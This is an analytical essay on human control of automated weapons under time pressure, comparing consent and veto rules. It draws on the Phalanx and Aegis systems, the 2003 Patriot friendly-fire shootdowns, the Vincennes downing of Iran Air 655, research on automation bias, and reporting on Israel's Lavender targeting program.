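A simple model with invented numbers shows how a consent rule and a veto rule differ when people run out of time. Suppose a weapon's computer marks 100 tracks as hostile, of which 98 are real threats and two are friendly aircraft. One operator reviews them and is right 90% of the time for both threats and friendly aircraft. "Engaged" means only that the weapon fires.

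If the operator always answers in time, the consent and veto rules give the same result. The weapon engages the tracks the operator judges hostile, on average 90% of the threats and 10% of the friendly aircraft. If only 30% of the answers arrive in time, the weapon holds fire on the other 70% of tracks under the consent rule and fires at all of them under the veto rule.

| Answers in time | Rule | Threats engaged, of 98 | Threats not engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged, of 2 |
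|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Consent or veto | 88 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 30% | Consent | 26 | 72 | 0.06 |
| 30% | Veto | 95 | 3 | 1.46 |

The two rules therefore differ only when time is short. When answers come late, the consent rule spares nearly all the friendly aircraft but lets through almost three-quarters of the threats. The veto rule stops nearly all the threats, but on average it hits more than half of the friendly aircraft.

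The operator's accuracy doesn't affect the size of this difference, because consent and veto produce the same result for every track the operator answers. The difference comes entirely from the unanswered tracks, which in this example contain 49 threats for every friendly aircraft. Switching from consent to veto therefore means engaging one more friendly aircraft for every 49 additional threats engaged. A crew under mass attack may well accept that. If half the tracks were friendly, switching would mean engaging one more friendly aircraft for each additional threat, which hardly anyone would accept.

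The model probably makes the veto rule look safer than it is, because it assumes that answers about friendly aircraft arrive late no more often than other answers. Operators are likely to spend longest on tracks that puzzle them, such as a friendly jet that the computer has marked as hostile. If neither of the two friendly aircraft gets an answer in time, both are hit under the veto rule. The model also assumes that the operator is right 90% of the time, however rushed. Time pressure makes people worse at telling correct AI output from faulty output, according to a study by Hermanns and Teubner cited in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026). An operator who rushed to answer all 100 tracks and got only 60% right would engage 59 threats and 0.8 friendly aircraft under either rule.

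### Warships: the Phalanx gun and Aegis

The USS Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed a Houthi missile about 1.6 km from the ship, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). Tollast gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h for Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2. At that speed, the missile was about 5 seconds from the ship. Anyone who wanted to decide whether the gun should fire had to do so earlier, by choosing its mode.

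American destroyers had previously shot down such missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Intercepting a missile farther away is safer but leaves less time to decide. Under the earlier example's assumptions, moving the intercept of a 300 m/s missile from 2 km to eight miles (about 13 km) cuts the decision window from 72 seconds to about 18. A crew that wants to keep the gun in reserve may therefore have little time to decide, even against a fairly slow missile.

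Ammunition also limits the Phalanx gun, even when no person is involved in the decision to fire. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and its magazine holds 1,550. That is enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire before somebody has to reload, so a large enough salvo of missiles can overwhelm the gun as well as the crew.

Some of the gun's targets are slow. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer version of the Phalanx that let operators track and identify a target by sight before the gun engages it. They would hardly have time to do this with a missile. But a speedboat at 20 m/s takes 80 seconds to cover the last 1.6 km, which is long enough for someone to look at the boat and decide whether it is attacking. The gun could sensibly be allowed to fire at missiles unless an operator vetoes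 it, but required to have an operator's consent before firing at boats.

The Aegis combat system covers a much larger area. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College. An officer who spent 7 seconds on each of 100 tracks would need nearly 12 minutes to look at them all once. To deal with this, crews write "doctrine statements" before they reach a dangerous area. These are if-then rules based on a track's position, height, course, speed and identity, including its reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the radio system military aircraft use to identify themselves. The rules sort the tracks and can take an engagement as far as a missile launch.

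Montgomery, a Navy commander, writes that the US Navy nonetheless puts a deliberate human break before an Aegis launch. The break is part of the doctrine statements, and a keyed switch can also disable the missile launchers. This makes Aegis a human-in-the-loop system in practice, although it can also run with a human on the loop. Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, gives a different account in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute. Carey writes that the commander chooses among sets of rules and the system carries them out without approval for every intercept. Both accounts can be right if captains change the settings according to the danger, as the design allows.

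Montgomery considers the human break increasingly dangerous and opens with a fictional scene. Chinese missiles approach a destroyer in the South China Sea at three times the speed of sound while its launchers are locked, and fewer than 5 seconds remain when the alarm sounds. At that speed, a missile takes about 27 seconds to reach the ship from the horizon in the earlier example, so more than 20 seconds have passed before the alarm. The story does not establish whether the crew or the radar was responsible for this delay, which weakens it as an argument against human approval. If the radar detected the missiles late, an automatic launch would have started late too.

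The officers Montgomery interviewed also wanted a person involved because radar clutter, of the kind crews met in the Red Sea, can look like a target. Launching faster doesn't help when no target is there.

### Drones and lost links

Defenders may have no more time to respond to small drones than to missiles, even though small drones fly slowly. Borghoff and colleagues simulated a stretch of coast defended by two drones and a ground vehicle, with an intruder approaching at 6 m/s, about the speed of a bicycle. The software will not send an interceptor until a supervisor approves.

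The sensors took about 12 seconds from first detection to confirm the threat. Microphones picked up the drone first, a radio receiver about 7 seconds later, then the radar and finally a camera. Almost all of this time passed while the drone was flying into range of the next sensor. Matching the radar and radio reports took less than a millisecond, so faster computers would have saved almost no time.

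The researchers then delayed the supervisor's approval. The system responded in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but never at a delay of 20 seconds. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and the software treated each confirmation as valid for 10 seconds, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds to approve. The drone had not yet hit anything when that time ran out. The designers made confirmations expire so that people would not approve an attack based on old evidence. That is sensible, but their choice of 10 seconds determined more than half of the time available for human thought. Borghoff and colleagues recommend choosing this figure with the expected decision time in mind.

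No real supervisor took part, so the experiment measured how long the system would wait, not how well a person would decide. It does show that where the sensors point matters. The intruding drone was slow enough for a cyclist to keep up with, but when it came from behind, it never entered the camera's view, and the system did not confirm the threat in any of 20 runs. In those runs, a supervisor would have had no time to intervene.

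When the weapon is a drone far from its operator, the radio link reduces the time available to intervene, because the video has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly a quarter of a second each way, and processing the video adds more. Half a second hardly matters in a 15-second window, but it takes up about a quarter of a 1.9-second window.

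Jamming is worse because it can leave the operator no time to intervene. Carey describes a belt 15 to 25 km deep on each side of the front in Ukraine, where jamming routinely cuts the link between drones and their operators. Many drones there can finish an attack by themselves, so the operator's part often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact. If a drone locks on at 300 m and flies at 30 m/s, the operator cannot call it off during the last 10 seconds. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine are developing drones with artificial intelligence partly to get round jamming and partly to rely less on operators.

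Carey concludes that requiring a person to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead". That goes too far as a general claim, and Carey allows exceptions. People can still approve attacks deliberately where there is no jamming, or when the drone trails a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The conclusion is much stronger for the jammed belt, where time may run out before the operator has seen the target clearly.

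### Gaining and losing time

The most effective way to lengthen the window is to detect the missile earlier, and for a low-flying missile the simplest way to do that is to put the radar higher. An aircraft radar at 3,000 m has a horizon of about 235 km for a missile flying at 5 m. If the radar is powerful enough and the aircraft can pass the track to the ship, the crew has about four minutes to decide how to respond to the 900 m/s missile, instead of 15 seconds. The ship then depends on a data link, which can fail or carry a wrong label for the track.

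The missile's own height matters for the same reason. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1,700 m/s near the ground. If one could skim the sea at that speed, it would leave less than 2 seconds in the earlier example. But hypersonic missiles spend most of their flight much higher, where a ship's radar might detect one 200 km away. The same formula then gives about 100 seconds. This is an upper limit, because it may not be clear until late where a missile that can turn is headed, and a ship that intercepts it farther out has to fire sooner. The ballistic missiles that left the Carney's crew so little time also fly high. Nuclear missiles have even longer flight times, measured in minutes.

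A crew can also gain time after firing if they can destroy their own interceptor in flight or make it miss. This extends the time for a veto by up to the interceptor's flight time, which is only 3.3 seconds in the example but may be half a minute for a distant target. But somebody has to notice the mistake and know what to do at once. In 1992 the American carrier USS Saratoga fired two missiles during a NATO exercise because an operator mistook a drill for a real order. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, the officer in charge learned of the error as soon as the crew reported the launch, but 17 seconds after the launch "it got worse", as the Turkish destroyer Muavenet was in the missiles' path.

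Recognising a mistake can also take far longer than an interceptor's flight. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that after the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in December 2024, the strike group's battle watch captain went almost five minutes without giving an order to stop. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile fired at the second jet deactivated before impact, while the jet's crew saw it pass just behind them and explode in the water. It is unclear whether anyone on the ship ordered the deactivation.

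Being able to destroy an interceptor in flight makes both rules safer for friendly aircraft, because it gives people a chance to reverse a wrong approval or a wrong automatic shot. It doesn't help when approval comes too late, because the incoming missile has already passed the point where the ship could have stopped it.

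## Air-defence crews with seconds to decide

Several times, American crews with very little time to decide have shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. Two of these cases led to detailed official inquiries. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Shorter accounts are sometimes unclear about who or what fired the missiles, which is important for judging human control.

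### The Tornado over Kuwait

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a command station, where two operators watch symbols move across a map of the sky. In Iraq, the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, noted that they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

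The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The main account of its loss is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 feet. McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives toward the runway.

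The Patriot computer classified the diving Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its path met the criteria, and the operators saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The next check was the radio identification system, IFF. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered a query at any point in the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

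Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1. The battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, this might have made it harder to get the codes. Without the equipment, the operators also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. McCarthy adds that the radio relay was probably too slow for them to ask anyone during what looked like an attack. The missing equipment had therefore probably deprived them of two ways to identify the aircraft, and the third had failed without anyone knowing.

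The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had intercepted an Iraqi missile the day before. The Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, but says the training had concentrated on generic threats and had not covered how to spot false alarms. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But nothing on their screens suggested a false alarm, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

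FlightGlobal also says the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode". In the British inquiry, "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal connection to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The inquiry says the battery's crew launched the missile, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report by the think tank CNAS, says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode in which a person had to approve each engagement. This was human-in-the-loop control, and the Tornado's crew died because the operators gave their consent. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the operators had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

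### The F/A-18 over Karbala

On 24 or 25 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. Nobody was hurt. In an account in the AI Incident Database, Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described screens showing incoming ballistic missiles that were really friendly aircraft or nothing at all. At one point a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

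According to CNAS, the Army responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot systems on standby so that they could not launch automatically, but this precaution failed on 2 April.

Larry Lewis describes the incident in a 2018 paper for the research organisation CNA. Patriot batteries had moved into central Iraq because of explicit threats of chemical attacks on the advancing troops. Two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 radar surveillance aircraft was tracking them and reporting them as friendly. The Patriot unit was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and had not matched its tracks with the E-3's. The Patriot system then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending. The operator did not examine the track before ordering the firing units to switch to "operate", and a few seconds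 later the system fired by itself.

CNAS attributes this effect to the battery's automatic firing mode, which let it engage anything it classified as a threat once it was ready. The operator either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Standby had worked as a consent rule, which the order to operate replaced with a veto rule that left only a few seconds to intervene. The operator may have thought the decision to fire was still to come, but the order was the last human decision before the launch.

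Central Command's summary of its investigation describes a larger role for people. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, since two Patriot systems tracking the same jet may well make the same error.

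These accounts disagree about what the system detected. Lewis and Central Command describe a system that mistook the jet for a missile. CNAS describes a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and a Patriot missile that may have been launched with no real target and then homed in on the jet nearby. The accounts also leave unclear whether anyone meant to fire. The command centre's order to launch could be the same order that Lewis describes as a change of mode, since in automatic mode the two had the same result. If the centre meant to launch, people chose to attack a target they had misidentified. If it meant only to get the battery ready, they may have been surprised when the battery fired.

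According to both CNAS and Lewis, a person approved only the step that allowed the Patriot system to fire in the F/A-18 shootdown. CNAS's later statement that humans were in the loop for both Patriot shootdowns is therefore right only for the Tornado.

### What Patriot did well, and for which war

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles killed anyone or did any damage, and the board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

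Outsiders had reason to be cautious about this record. The US Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47 in the 1991 Gulf War, then cut its claim to 24. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional review, said the best evidence supported between zero and four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. But the critics in that article were speaking in April 2003, before the military had released any details. The board had more evidence, and counted an engagement as a success only if enough other sensors had observed it. The Iraqi missiles in 2003 were easier to hit because they were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. Even so, the system made soldiers on the ground safer.

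The board criticised Patriot for being set up for a different kind of war. Its operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust its software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

The sky over Iraq was therefore very different from the mostly hostile one in which a veto rule does little harm. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but with about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At that scale, even a very rare error will probably kill someone. According to CNAS, Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them brought down friendly aircraft, a rate that Army investigators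 called unacceptable.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. This is a fair question about the policy, but an order not to shoot at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the operators thought they were shooting at missiles.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make this possible. It also wanted the military to repair Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and called for better links between air-defence systems.

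More operator control has a drawback when missiles arrive in large numbers. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reported that American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, with no American or Qatari casualties. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a crew there could expect about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail", according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*.

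### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Will Rogers, the captain of the cruiser Vincennes, gave the order to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 himself, so automatic firing did not cause its loss. His ship had the Aegis combat system, which was then new to combat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which forms most of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The report opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

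The crew had good reason to expect an attack. US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy told its captains that they could defend their ships without waiting to be fired on. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both military and civilian aircraft used, and on 2 July another American ship had warned one of them away. Intelligence reports also warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

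On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at up to 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Meanwhile, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule and heading toward the ship.

The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Crowe wrote that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute. According to the Department of Defense report, Rogers had to act before it came much closer than 10 miles if he wanted to have time for another shot and stay out of reach of an air-launched missile.

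The first serious error was misidentifying the airliner. An operator on the Vincennes read an IFF reply in Mode II, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending Mode II. The operator had set the IFF equipment to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, and this setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the equipment may have picked up a different aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information center questioned the identification.

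The other error concerned altitude. Rogers received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, although it was still climbing. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles away at 13,500 feet, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*.

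Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly, and the inquiry never fully explained how the crew got it wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's conclusion that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The crew may have misread the figures because they expected an attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. Aegis had tracked the airliner as number 4474, but then switched it to the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for it, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, somebody correctly told him that it was descending.

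*The Vincennes Incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this mix-up as one possible cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a crew that expected a dive would be less likely to question a report of one. If the mix-up did cause the error, accurate sensors were not enough, because the system made it easy to ask about the wrong aircraft.

Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive. He argued that an aircraft could attack from 13,000 feet, and that too much else about this one looked threatening. It had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. But its silence was weak evidence of hostility. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* points out that the pilot was probably busy listening to air traffic controllers and might not have known the warnings were for him even if he heard them.

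In defending Rogers, Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came. The ship was under a consent rule, but Crowe presents Rogers as reasoning that he would fire unless something showed that the aircraft was harmless. A consent rule gives little protection to someone who has no way of proving they are harmless.

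Crowe also had a personal interest in this argument because he had given the first public account. He had said that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed.

Aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, Captain David Carlson saw the same contact climbing steadily, with none of the electronic emissions of an F-14, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than his own.

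### Three shots compared

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine indicated | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile | Accurate altitude, but no aircraft type |
| Last human action | The crew launched a missile | An operator made the battery ready, or a command centre ordered a launch | The captain ordered the launch |
| Rule in force | Consent | Veto, if the battery fired automatically | Consent |
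| Time available | About a minute | A few seconds after the change of mode | Under five minutes |

People who had to approve each shot made fatal mistakes under time pressure, and so did people supervising a machine that could fire on its own. Three shootdowns cannot show which arrangement is safer. Inquiries are held after disasters, and nobody has a comparable count of the times a crew held fire when a track was wrongly identified as a missile.

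These cases do not suggest that removing the operator would have helped, either. The Patriot computer had already classified the Tornado as a missile, so it would have fired without an operator too. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and whether it would have fired at Flight 655 automatically depends on the criteria people had given it. CNAS argues that people limited the damage in Iraq because operators could stop the system when it went wrong, while a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. This is plausible, though the loss of the F/A-18 shows how easily the main precaution against automatic launches could fail.

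Time pressure is only part of the explanation. The Vincennes crew had several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew in Kuwait, and Carlson, who was not in the middle of the gunfight, reached the right answer in the same few minutes. Expectation also mattered, as it did when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024. Its strike group had arrived in the Red Sea only a week before, and the Houthis had just answered the group's first attack sooner than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

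Other causes were in place long before the crews went on duty. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, traces such accidents to software decisions that designers may have made decades earlier, often with little input from the people who would use it. After visiting a mock-up of Aegis, Crowe recommended that the large screens in front of the captain show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Lewis's paper for CNA counts planners' failure to set up return corridors for friendly aircraft in Iraq among the missed chances for human control.

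The Defense Science Board's remedy, requiring a separate approval for each shot, might have saved the F/A-18's pilot if the operator had used the extra step to look at the track. It would not have helped the Tornado, because the air-defence crew that shot it down already had the power to approve each shot. That crew needed a working link to headquarters, tighter criteria in the computer, and training in when to doubt the computer.

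## Why a person in control may not be deciding

The operators who shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, but they had little evidence except the computer's conclusion that the aircraft was a missile. A consent rule ensures that somebody acts before a weapon fires, but not that this person has formed their own judgment. Psychologists have studied three reasons why people in charge of a machine may stop judging: their attention fades during a long watch, they lose track of a task the machine is doing for them, or they accept its answers without checking them enough. Armed forces can produce the same result by giving people too many targets to examine, or by asking for hardly any examination.

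### Long watches in which nothing happens

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and other air-defence systems. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that in 2004 he was forwarded an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss in Texas, asking how to make a crew vigilant at the right time when its job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

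The Defense Science Board's figures for the 2003 war suggest that Vane was hardly exaggerating. They work out to one ballistic missile engaged for every 200 days a Patriot unit spent in the field, so most crews probably never saw one.

Hawley thinks automation makes such a watch harder. Operators have less to do from moment to moment, but a complex system gives them more indicators to monitor, and monitoring is tiring and stressful. After the system has been right many times, people come to believe that it always is, and they skip checks they would otherwise make. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert for long under these conditions. He writes that officials will still say a system is under human control when this means little more than "a warm body" at the console.

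By Hawley's account, the Army added to the problem after the 1991 Gulf War. Confident in Patriot's automatic mode, it shortened training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley had urged caution in a 1992 working paper. Years later, a warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew may have a veto but are not prepared to use it.

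This is the testimony of one well-placed expert, and it doesn't measure how quickly attention declines or how many errors result. Boredom is also a poor explanation for the loss of the Tornado, because that crew had been in action only the day before. The unquestioning trust that Hawley describes fits much better.

### Taking over from a machine

Vane's "one minute of panic" comes when something unusual happens and the crew have to work out what is going on. Hawley describes it as a mad scramble to regain situation awareness.

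Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies the kind of rules a human expert would use. They varied how much control people kept. Then the system failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program plan a route can do so without thinking about the alternatives, which they would have to consider if they planned it themselves.

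*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people performed simulated control tasks at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. Automation helped most when it carried out the actions, but only while it was working. When it failed, people who had left the actions to it recovered less well.

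Neither experiment involved weapons, so the delay in a combat information center could be quite different. Research on driving gives a rough idea of the scale. Drivers who took back control of an automated car needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to their normal standard of driving. A crew that took as long to recover would use up the entire 15-second decision window in the earlier example of a fast sea-skimming missile.

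A veto rule is especially prone to this problem, because people do nothing until the machine makes a mistake and then must understand the mistake at once. Requiring consent helps only if people do some of the work of detecting, tracking and identifying the target. An operator who presses "approve" after a computer has done all three may be as passive as one who merely watches.

### Accepting the machine's answer

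Automation bias can affect people even when they are paying attention. They may act on a machine's bad advice, or fail to act because the machine has given no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take a machine's advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to judge an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, people gave an answer, received a recommendation supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the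 advice was right.

Knowing more about AI first raised and then lowered people's reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The probability of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn liken the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

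Changing an answer doesn't necessarily show bias, since it makes sense to correct a mistake on good advice. These participants also had good reason to want help, because in practice rounds with no time limit they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than guessing. People who were good at the task relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after its advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

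Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted actual errors, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice score and knowledge of AI.

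Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Some participants may have distrusted the AI, and others may have been attached to their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a real case, saying its crew rejected a correct identification of the airliner by Aegis. But Aegis was right about the airliner's altitude, not its identity.

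These results count against the idea that people will approve whatever a machine proposes. They may still understate the danger in an air-defence unit, because everyone in the experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A Patriot operator sees the computer's label first and may never form a separate opinion. The cadets also did not have to fear that a missile would kill them if they hesitated. The experiment did not test the second form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it.

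More reliable computers may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more reliable computer makes fewer mistakes, but its operator may catch a smaller share of them.

### Seconds for each target

The best-known account of people approving targets at great speed is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of the war in Gaza for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting. They said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before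 authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male.

The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have removed only the women. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham explained that the program gave people in Gaza a score and that the army treated anyone above a chosen threshold as a militant.

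The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, notes that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

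Abraham's sources are anonymous, and *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify their accounts. Abraham says on the podcast that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. The 20-second figure, however, seems to describe one officer's habit.

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 supports parts of both versions. Three people familiar with Lavender told the newspaper that it scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which contradicts the IDF's denial. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related program, far longer than 20 seconds. But the army had reduced the pieces of human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One source said that at certain times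 analysts had to confirm only that the target was male, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the predictions.

The Post's reporting suggests that checking varied widely, from hours of work to none. Kahn and colleagues cite it when they call the early accounts of decisions made in seconds probably incorrect, but it doesn't support so firm a conclusion.

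Simple arithmetic helps to show whether the number of targets forced officers to hurry:

seconds per decision = 3,600 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per hour

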